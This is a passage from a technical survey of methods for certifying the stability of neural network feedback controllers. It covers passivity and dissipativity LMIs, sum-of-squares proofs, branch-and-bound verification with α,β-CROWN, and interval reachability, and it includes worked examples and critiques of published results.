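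[ Q₁ + αR₂, −S₁ + αS₂ᵀ ; −S₁ᵀ + αS₂, R₁ + αQ₂ ] ≺ 0.

The proof follows that of the passivity theorem, with V₁ + αV₂ as the storage function. Without external signals, the weighted sum of the supply rates is the quadratic form of this matrix in y₁ and y₂. For two gain bounds, the condition is γ₁² < α < 1/γ₂², and a suitable α exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ < 1. For passivity indices, α = 1 recovers ρ₁ + ν₂ > 0 and ρ₂ + ν₁ > 0. Two passive systems whose indices are all zero produce the zero matrix and narrowly fail these strict inequalities.

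### Learning a dissipative controller from demonstrations

*Dissipative Imitation Learning for Robust Dynamic Output Feedback* (Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman, 2022) uses this theorem to learn a linear controller, rather than a neural one, from recordings of an expert. An observer x̂̇ = Âx̂ + B̂y estimates the state, and the controller's output is Ĉx̂. The engineer fixes the observer and trains Ĉ so that Ĉx̂ matches the expert's commands as closely as possible, subject to an LMI that gives the controller the required Q, S and R.

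For passivity the LMI reduces to

PÂ + ÂᵀP ⪯ 0 and Ĉ = 2B̂ᵀP.

The equation is Hill and Moylan's condition that the output must match the input, so the only unknown is P. The problem is convex and always has a solution if the observer is stable. It doesn't include a model of the plant. The proof requires only that the plant be dissipative, which often follows from physics even when masses and stiffnesses are uncertain.

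They tested this on a chain of four masses joined by springs and dampers, with a force on each mass as input and the velocities as output. Such a chain is passive for all positive parameter values. When the parameters differed from the model by 50 percent and training used a single demonstration, the passive learner stabilised all 50 random chains, while an unconstrained learner stabilised 70 percent of them. With more demonstrations, the unconstrained learner was stable too. A rival method that enforces stability through a model of the closed loop did worse when the model was wrong, stabilising 77.5 percent of chains at a parameter error of 25 percent.

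Their second example connects a passive chain of two masses to a nonlinear subsystem in the sector from −2 to −1. The matrix Q they print for the combined plant is negative definite, which would make the plant stable without control. But in the plant's equations, the nonlinear part pushes the first mass in its direction of motion about a thousand times as strongly as friction slows it. With the signs in those equations, the off-diagonal entries of Q are −2 instead of 1, and Q is not negative definite. Either the equations or the matrices contain a sign error. The learned controller was stable in every simulation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its stability for the plant as printed.

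Strong, LoCicero and Bridgeman (2023) extended the method to discrete time in *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Discrete Dynamic Output Feedback Control*, where training chooses all four matrices of the controller. The problem is no longer convex, so they use either projected gradient descent or a sequence of convex approximations. One of their plants is nonlinear:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4 sin x(k) + u(k),  y(k) = x(k) − 2u(k).

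Solving an LMI gives Q = −1, S = 3.556 and R = 29.333 for the plant, which corresponds to a sector from about −2.9 to 10.0. The controller must have Q = −29.867, S = 3.556 and R = 0.601, a sector from about −0.07 to 0.30. With α = 1, the matrix in the theorem is diagonal with negative entries −0.399 and −0.534, so the loop has finite gain.

All the constrained controllers were stable in tests, both on this plant and on ten random chains of three masses. Ordinary ReLU networks with three layers of 150 neurons, trained on the same short recordings, stabilised the chains in 20 to 65 percent of cases. On the nonlinear plant, smaller ordinary networks with 25 neurons per layer were always stable, but their stability was not proven. That plant is easy to stabilise because its state shrinks by at least 10 percent per step even without control. For the chains, projected gradient descent took 11 to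 16 seconds, and the ordinary networks took about one second or less. The convex approximations took from 26 seconds to 46 minutes, depending on the amount of data.

### Training a network under a convex condition

In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) certify neural controllers with memory. They split the plant into a linear part and a block that holds everything nonlinear or uncertain. The controller has the same structure, with the neurons as its nonlinear block. They call it a recurrent implicit network, and its equations are those of a continuous-time REN without biases. Unlike a passive REN, it has a guarantee only when combined with a particular plant model.

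Let p and q collect the inputs and outputs of both nonlinear blocks. Each block satisfies a quadratic inequality, and together these say that the form (p, q)ᵀM(p, q) is non-negative. The storage function V = xᵀPx depends on the states of the plant and the controller together. The loop is dissipative from a disturbance d to a performance output e if

V̇ + (p, q)ᵀM(p, q) ≤ s(d, e)

for all x, q and d. The supply rate s can demand stability (s = 0), a gain bound, or passivity of the whole loop.

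For a fixed controller, this test is an LMI in P and the neurons' multipliers. If the controller is also unknown, the test contains products of unknown matrices, which a change of variables absorbs, much as W = KZ did in the LMI for a passivating inner loop. Junnarkar and colleagues prove that, for a fixed description of the plant's nonlinear block, the new LMI has a solution exactly when some controller with as many states as the plant passes the original test. The method's conservatism comes instead from the quadratic V and the inequalities that replace the nonlinear terms.

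Training alternates between reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to improve a reward, and an LMI test of whether the new controller still has a certificate. If it doesn't, two further optimisations move the weights to a nearby controller that has one. For large networks, the arithmetic for these corrections grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons. Going from 16 neurons to 1,000, for a plant with two states, would multiply it by about 30 billion.

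On an upright pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, a certified network with 16 neurons and two states had a tenth of the cost of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The cost counted only control effort, and a fall ended the trial at no further cost, so two unconstrained networks learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall. Larger certified networks trained less reliably. Their average cost rose from 0.00 of the maximum with 8 neurons to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. The paper gives no run times.

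The proof for the pendulum replaces sin θ with the sector between 0 and θ, a bound that holds only up to 180 degrees from upright. The guarantee is therefore local, but the paper doesn't compute the region in which it holds. With s = 0, the inequality implies only that V never increases, and proving convergence would require a strict inequality.

The other experiment concerns a cart that carries a flexible rod. The LMI uses a rigid model with two states plus an uncertain block large enough to cover the flexible model with four states. The certificate bounds the gain from force disturbances to the cart's position and velocity at just under 1. The certified network with 16 neurons earned far more reward than the linear controller and nearly as much as the same network without constraints. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the corrections with a penalty on violations of the LMI,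 which avoids semidefinite programming during training. The penalty worked on the pendulum but earned only about a quarter of the reward on the cart. Both cart models are linear apart from the uncertainty.

### Deriving the controller from the supply rate

In *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025) don't train the controller directly. They assume that the full state can be measured and let Q, S and R depend on it. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, training looks for functions with

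V̇ ≤ xᵀQ(x)x + 2xᵀS(x)u + uᵀR(x)u,

where R is positive definite. For a given x, the input that makes the right-hand side smallest is

u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx,

and this is the controller. The right-hand side then equals −xᵀΔx with Δ = SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q. If Δ is positive definite, V falls along every trajectory except at the origin.

For the unstable plant ẋ = x + u, the function V = ½x² satisfies V̇ = x² + xu, so one can choose Q = 1, S = ½ and any R > 0. With R = 1/8, the controller is u = −4x and Δ = 1. Any R above ¼ would make Δ negative, and the controller would then have no stability proof.

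Checking the inequality for every state and every input would take many samples. For a fixed x, however, it is quadratic in u, so it holds for all u if

[ R, Sᵀx − ½gᵀ∇V ; (Sᵀx − ½gᵀ∇V)ᵀ, xᵀQx − ∇Vᵀf ] ⪰ 0.

This matrix depends only on x. Training penalises its negative eigenvalues at sampled states and uses gradient steps to search for states with worse violations, which it adds to the data. dReal, a solver that searches a region for points satisfying a formula, then either finds a violation or proves that there is none. Any violation it finds goes back into the training data.

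The controller is also optimal, but for a cost determined by the certificate. In the example, u = −4x minimises the integral of x² + u²/8. An engineer usually wants to minimise a different cost, so Wang and colleagues add a training term that brings the implied cost closer to the desired one. They used networks with a single hidden layer for V, Q and S. The table shows the average cost over 30 random starts. The Lyapunov method trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, and the last column shows results for a network trained only to reduce the cost, without a guarantee.

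| Plant | Neurons per function | Lyapunov method | Dissipativity, cost not fitted | Dissipativity, cost fitted | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8 | 119.7 | 75.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Pendulum, controller with memory | 32 | 125.7 | 42.5 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Rod on cart | 20 | 3,191.2 | 412.9 | 361.3 | 284.0 |

The Lyapunov method's high values are expected because it did not train for cost. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which adding a guarantee raises the cost by between zero and about a quarter. A fourth test used a linear circuit whose optimal controller is known. The method with a fitted cost matched that controller at 19.5. The network trained only for cost scored 15.0, which appears better than optimal because the network didn't bring the circuit to rest.

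The verified regions differ greatly in size. The pendulum's region covers angles up to 180 degrees and speeds up to 2 radians per second, but the region for the rod on the cart limits each of the four states to at most 0.1 in magnitude. The paper reports no run times.

### Training against counterexamples

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (April 2026) keeps the plant's known nonlinear terms exact and uses quadratic inequalities only for what is truly unknown. The loop obeys x(k+1) = F(x, w, d), where d is a disturbance and w is the output of an uncertain block. It is robustly dissipative on a set of states and a set of disturbances if two statements hold for every allowed uncertain block. States that start in the set stay in it, and some storage function V satisfies

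V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ Σ s(d(k), e(k)),

where the sum runs over the steps from 0 to K − 1. If the set contains all states with V(x) ≤ c, it is enough to check a single step:

V(F(x, w, d)) ≤ c and V(F(x, w, d)) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e)

for all x in the set and all allowed w and d.

The storage function is a quadratic form multiplied by a neural correction,

V(x) = xᵀPx · (1 + a tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0))), with 0 < a < 1,

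which is positive away from the origin for any network ψ. Training starts from a controller and a matrix P that come from an LMI. It penalises violations at random points and at the worst points that gradient descent can find. Another penalty rewards a larger set. When the search finds no more violations, simulations show how far the region could grow, and training continues there. At the end, α,β-CROWN, a verifier that researchers also use for Lyapunov functions, looks for the largest c that it can prove.

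The plant is again the upright pendulum, but the motor's maximum torque is now only 2 percent above the largest torque from gravity. The controller has eight ReLU neurons and two states. In one experiment, the certificate bounds the gain from torque disturbances of up to a tenth of the motor's limit. In the other, it proves stability even if the actual torque differs from the commanded torque by up to 25 percent. The times come from a desktop computer with a fast graphics card.

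| Guarantee | Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Relative to LMI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain bound | LMI | 0.16 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Gain bound | α,β-CROWN before training | 8.2 | 51.2 | 9 |
| Gain bound | V trained | 10.8 | 67.5 | 36 |
| Gain bound | V and controller trained | 12.5 | 78.1 | 32 |
| Robust stability | LMI | 0.80 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Robust stability | α,β-CROWN before training | 6.0 | 7.6 | 21 |
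| Robust stability | V trained | 7.1 | 8.9 | 106 |
| Robust stability | V and controller trained | 8.1 | 10.2 | 115 |

Most of the 78-fold gain came from the change of verification method rather than from training. For the same controller and the same V, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times as large as the LMI's, and training added a factor of 1.5. The LMI kept P fixed and searched only for the largest level c, so a search for a better P might have narrowed the gap.

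The loop's state includes the controller's two states as well as the plant's. The area counts a plant state as certified if some starting state of the controller puts the loop in the region, so the engineer may have to set the controller's starting state accordingly. The gain bound of 100 is loose. By that bound alone, a steady disturbance at its limit of 0.075 newton metres could keep the state at an average distance of 7.5 from upright, more than a full turn. The guarantee that the state never leaves the region is more useful.

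The proof also excludes a small ball around the origin, because the verifier proves strict inequalities and these fail at the equilibrium, where both sides are zero. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself would take a separate local argument.

### Train, certify, retrain

The scheme of Calafiore and El Ghaoui (July 2026) separates training from certification, but it covers only linear plants. Its controllers are static and implicit:

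η = φ(Wη + Uy + b),  u = Ky + Vη + d.

Here V is a weight matrix, and b and d are biases. The controller solves the equation for η at every step and has no memory. Like the REN, this form includes ordinary feedforward networks. If W creates loops among the neurons, the equation may have several solutions or none. For example, the single-neuron equation η = relu(2η + y) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when y = −1 and none when y = 1. The equation is guaranteed to have exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of W sum to less than 1, because each pass through the neurons then shrinks the difference between any two candidate values of η.

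The scheme runs in a cycle:

1. Train the controller in simulation, and after each update restore the limit on the rows of W.
2. Fix the weights and solve an LMI for a quadratic Lyapunov function and the neurons' multipliers.
3. If the LMI has no solution, add a penalty for its violation or change the architecture, and train again.

The engineer accepts a controller only if it satisfies the LMI or passes a separate check on a region, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how training went. However, the cycle may never produce such a controller.

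Calafiore and El Ghaoui also prove that a neural controller can outperform every linear one. Their plant is

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with |u| ≤ 1,

and x(0) is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A linear controller that respects the limit can have a slope of at most 1 in its first move, so it can at best shrink x to half its size. Two ReLU neurons can produce the command −1.5x, clipped to the limits, which brings every state up to ⅔ in magnitude to zero in one step. The expected sum of x² is 0.361 for this controller and at least 0.417 for any linear controller, even one with memory.

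The LMI cannot certify this controller, because the plant is unstable with the neurons switched off. Calafiore and El Ghaoui instead prove convergence by calculating directly that |x| is at most ½ after one step and zero after two.

### When the plant or the network changes

A passivity index stays valid when the engineer replaces the other part of the loop. The certificates of Junnarkar and colleagues, of the counterexample method, and of Calafiore and El Ghaoui do not, because each storage function is proved to decrease for only one combination of plant and controller. After retraining, the engineer has to check the whole loop again. For the pendulum, this check took about two seconds with the LMI and between 9 and 99 minutes with α,β-CROWN. If the model includes an uncertain block, the certificate covers every plant within the stated uncertainty, as with the rigid and the flexible rod,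 but it does not cover new controller weights.

The method of Wang and colleagues is less tied to one plant. Its controller stabilises any plant that is dissipative with the same supply rate, so a new plant with the same state variables needs only a check of its own. Their theorem also leaves room for other controllers, because the supply rate equals

(u + R⁻¹Sᵀx)ᵀR(u + R⁻¹Sᵀx) − xᵀΔx.

The same certificate proves stability for any controller that keeps this quantity negative everywhere except at the origin. In the example with R = 1/8, this allows every command between about −6.8x and −1.2x. A retrained network that stays within these limits needs no new analysis of the plant.

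The imitation-learning methods of Strong and colleagues keep the two checks fully separate, but only for linear controllers. Junnarkar and colleagues point out that separation can also be used at the level of a larger system, because a closed loop certified as passive from d to e can serve as a passive component of that system.

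## What do Lyapunov methods prove that passivity does not?

The storage functions in a passivity proof add up to a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that falls along the loop's trajectories, but its form is restricted. If the network is static, this Lyapunov function is just the plant's storage function S(x), which the engineer can choose without knowing the network. S must also satisfy the passivity inequality for every possible command, although the network gives only one command in each state.

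A general Lyapunov function V can depend on the network, and it only has to fall under the commands that the network actually gives. This makes it possible to prove that a pendulum stays upright. Let φ be the angle from upright, and let the network read the angle instead of the speed:

φ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = sin φ − 0.6ω − π(φ).

The pendulum isn't passive from torque to angle, so the passivity theorem doesn't apply. But the function

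V = ½ω² + cos φ − 1 + ∫₀^φ π(s) ds

has the derivative −0.6ω². The integral is the energy of a spring that pushes back with torque π(φ), and it appears in V even though the network has no memory. V has its minimum at the top if the slope of π at zero exceeds 1. For π(φ) = 2 tanh φ, V also grows without bound in every direction, and upright is the only resting position. The pendulum therefore returns upright from every starting state, provided the sensor counts full turns.

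If the network reads both the angle and the speed, there is generally no such formula, and a computer has to search for V. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, notes that a smooth Lyapunov function exists whenever the loop is asymptotically stable. So if a search fails on such a loop, either the family of functions was too small or the check was too coarse.

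### Quadratic functions with one multiplier per neuron

The LMI of Yin and colleagues uses one multiplier per neuron and a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, with x measured from the equilibrium. For an unstable plant it needs local sector bounds, because the global bounds allow every neuron to output zero. If the inputs of all first-layer neurons stay between −δ and δ, the lower slope of the tanh sector is tanh(δ)/δ.

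To keep trajectories within these limits, the method adds a condition for each first-layer neuron i, whose row of weights is Wᵢ:

[ δ², Wᵢ ; Wᵢᵀ, P ] ⪰ 0,

which is equivalent to WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ². It places the ellipse V(x) ≤ 1 between the lines Wᵢx = −δ and Wᵢx = δ. Since V falls inside the ellipse, no trajectory leaves it, and the ellipse is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. A larger δ leaves room for a larger ellipse but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

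Their first example is an upright pendulum with two states, a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and a motor whose maximum torque is 95 percent of gravity's maximum torque. They set δ = 0.1, which keeps the first layer almost exactly linear throughout the certified ellipse, since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997. They also replaced the sine with bounds that hold up to 42 degrees from upright.

The second example is a car travelling at 28 metres per second, modelled with four states and controlled by a network of the same size. The certificate covers steering errors with a gain of up to 10 percent. Adding a constraint that links each neuron's values at successive time steps raised the determinant of the inverse of P from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The paper describes this determinant as proportional to the volume of the certified region, but the volume grows with its square root, so the region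 became about 1.9 times as large. But the constraint also adds a state to the Lyapunov function for each neuron, which enlarges P from a 4-by-4 to a 68-by-68 matrix.

The number of neurons limits this method even without the additional constraint. Yin and colleagues don't report run times, but Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues measured run times of about a second for small networks.

### Sums of squares

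Sum-of-squares methods allow V to be a polynomial of higher degree and keep polynomial plant dynamics exact. They describe the network by polynomial inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0 in the state x and the neuron outputs w. Newton and Papachristodoulou search for a positive definite polynomial V(x), sums of squares sᵢ and arbitrary polynomials tⱼ such that

−∇Vᵀf − Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ − Σⱼ tⱼhⱼ

is itself a sum of squares. As in the search for polynomial storage functions, the subtracted terms can't be negative for values that actually occur, so V̇ ≤ 0.

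The exact description of ReLU can recover information that the slope inequalities lose. Take the two-layer network w₁ = relu(y), w₂ = relu(w₁), for which the passivity LMI gave a shortage of 1/8. The exact description includes w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ w₁ and w₂(w₂ − w₁) = 0. Therefore

(w₂ − w₁)² = w₂(w₂ − w₁) − w₁(w₂ − w₁) ≤ 0,

so w₂ = w₁. Repeating this step removes any number of further layers. The argument multiplies two inequalities together, which the formulation of Detailleur and colleagues allows.

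To show that a polynomial of degree 2d in v variables is a sum of squares, a solver searches for a positive semidefinite matrix with (v + d)!/(v! d!) rows. With two states and 25 neurons, the matrix has 28 rows for a polynomial of degree two, 406 for degree four and 4,060 for degree six, unless the method can omit some terms. With ten states and 500 neurons, it has 511 rows for degree two and 130,816 for degree four.

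The nonlinear examples of Newton and Papachristodoulou are correspondingly small. Besides their Duffing oscillator, they certified an unstable polynomial plant with three states and a pendulum with two, each controlled by a network with five layers of five tanh neurons. For the polynomial plant, a quadratic V gave a region close to the true region of attraction, which they estimated by exhaustive search. For the pendulum, they found a V of degree four on a box reaching 0.3 radians and 1.4 radians per second from upright, and certified a larger region than an earlier method had. The methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda found no certificate for the pendulum loop. Using a quadratic V on a smaller box, Newton and Papachristodoulou also proved stability for every pendulum length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. They give no run times.

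Korda handled much larger networks by using only quadratic polynomials. V can also depend on the neuron outputs, which are piecewise linear in x, so it can have a different shape in each linear region of the network. The table gives solver times in seconds for random linear plants whose controllers have one hidden layer of ReLUs. A dash means setting up the problem took more than two hours.

| States | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
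|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 59.04 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 10.95 | 31.77 | – |
| 30 | 1.38 | 15.41 | 59.42 | – |
| 50 | 45.77 | – | – | – |

The solver took 16.2 seconds with ten states and a network of 30 layers of 20 neurons each. The method certified every stable loop in these experiments. But the plants were linear and stable without control, so the results don't show that the method can handle hundreds of neurons on an unstable or nonlinear plant.

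Korda also extends the undecidability result for networks with clipped states to linear plants with ReLU controllers. Two ReLUs and a constant can reproduce clipping:

sat(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x − 1) − 1.

No formula therefore exists for calculating in advance which polynomial degree will be enough. However, if the system satisfies an assumption slightly stronger than exponential stability, a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on every closed and bounded set.

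Detailleur and colleagues credit this procedure with networks of several hundred neurons, a figure that comes from Korda's experiments. Their own networks have at most about a dozen neurons. One of their contributions is a pair of activation functions that resemble softplus and tanh but satisfy polynomial equations. The first is

φ(v) = v/2 + √(c + v²/4), which satisfies φ(φ − v) = c.

Networks that use it need no sector bounds. They also extend the method to RENs.

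Local proofs can go wrong if V is only non-negative. For the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k), the function V = (x² − 4)²/5 falls at every step that starts between −½ and ½, because V has a local maximum at the origin and the state is moving away from it. Earlier methods avoided this problem by allowing only simple functions such as xᵀPx. Detailleur and colleagues also search for a region that trajectories never leave, which permits a wider choice of V. They alternate between two optimisation steps, and the certified region never shrinks from one step to the next.

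They applied this to an unstable linear plant with two states and a motor limit. No controller can recover this plant once its second state reaches 2 in magnitude. The network imitated a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimisation at every step. It had two layers of five ReLUs, plus two ReLUs to clip the command. After seven rounds with polynomials of degree six, the certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can plan, but it included some states outside that set.

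Their other example is a spring with nonlinear damping, for which they report a global V of degree four. The matrix they print for V has a zero in its top-left corner but entries of up to 5 × 10⁻⁶ beside it, which is impossible for a positive semidefinite matrix. The violation is within the solver's tolerance, but a rigorous proof would need to correct it in exact arithmetic.

### Branch-and-bound

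The verifier α,β-CROWN splits the state space into boxes instead of looking for an algebraic proof. To see why splitting helps, consider the loop

x(k+1) = x(k) − ½ relu(x(k))

for positive x, with V = x². The state halves at each step, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they varied independently. For x between a and b, it bounds the next state by b − a/2. This bound is below a, which proves the decrease, only if b < 1.5a. The interval from 0.5 to 1 therefore fails as a whole, but it passes after splitting. Covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes 18 intervals, and no finite number reaches zero.

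α,β-CROWN loses less information than interval arithmetic because its bounds are linear functions of the state, which would be exact in this example. In more complicated loops they can still be too loose near the equilibrium, where the decrease itself approaches zero.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use it to check a condition on a box B around the equilibrium. Every state x in B, with next state x⁺, must satisfy one of two alternatives:

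- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c)V(x), and x⁺ is in B, or
- V(x) ≥ r.

Here c and r are positive numbers. The certified region consists of the states in B with V(x) < r. Trajectories that start there stay there, and each step reduces V to at most 1 − c times its previous value. This proves convergence at a known rate without the detectability condition that a passivity proof needs.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B and then kept only the largest level set of V that fits inside B. For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u(k) with two states, u = −x and V = |x|², they would certify the unit disk. The new condition certifies the square from −1 to 1 in each state, which has 27 percent more area. The new condition also made training possible on a planar quadrotor. Under the old condition, gradient descent always found a violation during training, because the condition also applied to states from which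 the controller might not be able to recover.

The Lyapunov function V is either quadratic or a neural network with an added term that keeps it positive away from the equilibrium. Training uses counterexamples found by gradient descent, as in the previous section, and penalises large weights to make the final check easier. If the controller can't measure the full state, training also produces a neural observer. The verifier then has to split the ranges of the observer's errors as well as those of the plant's states, which doubles the number of dimensions.

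| Plant | Measurement | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Path tracking | full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar rays | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The loops differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but Yang and colleagues also name dimension as the main remaining obstacle. Dividing each axis into ten gives 100 boxes in two dimensions and 100 million in eight. The verifier avoids most of these boxes by splitting only where necessary.

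The pendulum with an angle sensor is a demanding test because the motor can produce only a third of gravity's largest torque, so it can't hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. For both two-state plants with full measurements, the certified regions contain those of three earlier methods.

α,β-CROWN verified an earlier group's networks faster than that group's mixed-integer solver did for the larger plants. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole on a cart, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a planar aircraft with six states. Yang and colleagues found that the earlier aircraft check had missed parts of the box. They used the same incomplete set to keep the comparison fair, so neither aircraft time is for a complete proof.

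### Lyapunov functions that are positive by design

Choosing the architecture of V carefully can remove part of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several architectures. The most successful neural one was the PLNet (Polyak-Łojasiewicz network),

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|²,

where the network G can neither shrink nor stretch distances too much:

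μ|x − x′| ≤ |G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ ν|x − x′|, with μ > 0.

V therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|² for any choice of weights, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. It divides the state space into cells and maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) in each. It encodes each ReLU exactly, with a binary variable for each neuron that could be either on or off in that cell, and uses α,β-CROWN only to compute linear bounds on the plant. The problem grows with both the number of neurons, which adds binary variables, and the number of state dimensions, which adds cells.

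The controllers had 177 parameters, and the neural Lyapunov functions had between 321 and 342. After a successful proof, the verifier also checked rings outside the training region without retraining. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Plant | Lyapunov function | Certified area | Area after expansion | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 259 |
| Pendulum | ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 243 |
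| Pendulum | quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 159 |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 |
| Path tracking | ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 |

The quadratic function did better than the ordinary network on both plants, and after expansion it also beat the PLNet on path tracking. In another test, with one run per setting, the PLNet certified its largest regions when the ratio ν/μ was smallest. As this ratio approaches 1, V approaches a multiple of |x|². So on these two-state plants, a more flexible Lyapunov function wasn't always better.

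The pendulum areas are much larger than the 12.5 certified by the counterexample method in the previous section, but the problem is easier. The motor can produce about eight times gravity's largest torque, whereas in the earlier experiment it exceeded gravity's largest torque by 2 percent. The proof also concerns a simplified model that updates every 0.05 seconds. At 12 radians per second, which is inside the training region, the model's angle changes by 34 degrees in one step while gravity's torque stays constant. Full motor torque changes the speed by 8 radians per second in a step, so the result may not hold for a real pendulum at such speeds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from verification, so they don't prove asymptotic stability.

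### Does passivity scale better?

Separation alone does little to improve how the verification problem scales with the number of neurons. For a plant with 10 states and a network with 500 hidden neurons, Korda's matrix has about 1,040 rows, because V can depend on the neuron outputs at both the current and the next step. The passivity LMI for the same network has 510 rows.

For a plant with one state, the two kinds of LMI can be identical. An example is ẋ = −ρx + u with y = x, where a quadratic V must be a multiple of x². If both LMIs use slopes between 0 and 1, dividing the neuron-wise stability LMI by that multiple gives the passivity LMI with κ = ρ. The loss of sign information in deep networks therefore comes from the slope inequalities rather than from the separation. With more states, the Lyapunov method leaves P free, whereas passivity requires P to match the actuator to the sensor.

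Passive architectures and short summaries of the network reduce the computation needed for very large networks. Researchers have tested the summaries on very deep networks only with linear plants.

Passivity has a clearer advantage when the plant has many states and its energy is known. Cui and colleagues prove convergence for a platoon of 20 vehicles, each with at least one state, under their Neural-PI controller, without searching the state space. Yang and colleagues verify problems with at most eight dimensions. But each vehicle tends to return to its preferred speed without control, whereas a quadrotor falls. If the energy is unknown, the search for a storage function also grows with the number of states.

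A verifier could also use branch-and-bound to bound a network's shortage of passivity, and it would only have to split the range of the measurements. For a network that reads two speeds, that range has two dimensions, however many states the plant has. No one seems to have published run times for such a test on trained controllers.

The published experiments don't compare the two methods directly on nonlinear plants. The usual pendulum network has two inputs and one output, so the passivity test doesn't apply to it. The passive controllers have been tested on plants that no one has tried with the Lyapunov verifiers. A fair test could use a hanging robot arm with a motor and a speed sensor at every joint, since both methods apply to it. Researchers would train one network, run both checks on the same loop, and then vary the number of joints and the number of neurons separately.

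## What does reachability analysis prove, and for how long?

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states through time. The reachable set at time t contains every state that the loop can occupy at that moment after starting in a given set X₀. For a loop in discrete time, x(k+1) = g(x(k)), each reachable set is the image of the previous one:

X(k+1) = {g(x) : x in X(k)}, with X(0) = X₀.

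Li and colleagues note that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so tools compute a larger set X̂(k+1) that contains the image of X̂(k). *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that this method is sound. If X̂(k) contains X(k), then X̂(k+1) contains X(k+1), so the computation never misses a reachable state. If the enclosures contain no unsafe states, the loop doesn't reach any. If they do contain unsafe states, the result is "unknown", because the enclosures may be too large.

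### Two steps with numbers

Take the plant ẋ = u with y = x and the network π(y) = tanh(y). A computer reads the state every half second and holds its command in between, which gives

x(k+1) = x(k) − ½ tanh(x(k)).

Let the starting states range from −1 to 1. The simplest method bounds the network first and the plant second. The network's output lies between −0.762 and 0.762, so the method gives |x| ≤ 1 + 0.381 = 1.381 after one step, while the true maximum is 0.619. The estimate is too large because it combines the state 1 with the command that the network gives at −1. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) likewise notes that global bounds on the command disregard all interaction between network and plant.

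CROWN, a fast bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, keeps part of this interaction because it bounds the network's output by two linear functions of the state. Here one can choose

0.762x − 0.082 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.762x + 0.082.

The next state then lies within 0.041 of 0.619x, so |x| ≤ 0.660. The table gives the largest |x| at each step.

| Step | True set | Separate intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
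| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.619 | 1.381 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 1.821 | 0.386 |

With linear bounds, the excess over the true set grows from 7 percent to 12 percent in the second step, because that step starts from a set that is already too large and the new bounds add more error.

### The embedding method

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, treat plants in continuous time. They enclose the n states in a box and write a differential equation for its 2n bounds, which they call the embedding system. A single simulation of this system gives a box that contains the reachable set at every moment. At each time step the method does the following:

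1. Run CROWN on the current box to obtain linear bounds on the network.
2. Use these bounds to find the range of possible commands for each face of the box.
3. Bound how fast the plant can move outward through that face under those commands, and move the face at that speed.

The faces are enough because a trajectory can leave the box only through one of them.

The second step has three versions. For the loop ẋ = −tanh(x) and the box from −1 to 1, the upper face is the point x = 1, where the true velocity is −0.76. The global version allows every command the bounds permit anywhere in the box. With the lines above, it moves the face at +0.84, so the box grows. The hybrid version evaluates the same lines only on the face and gives −0.68. The local version recomputes the lines for each face and gives the exact −0.76, but it needs n CROWN calls per step instead of one.

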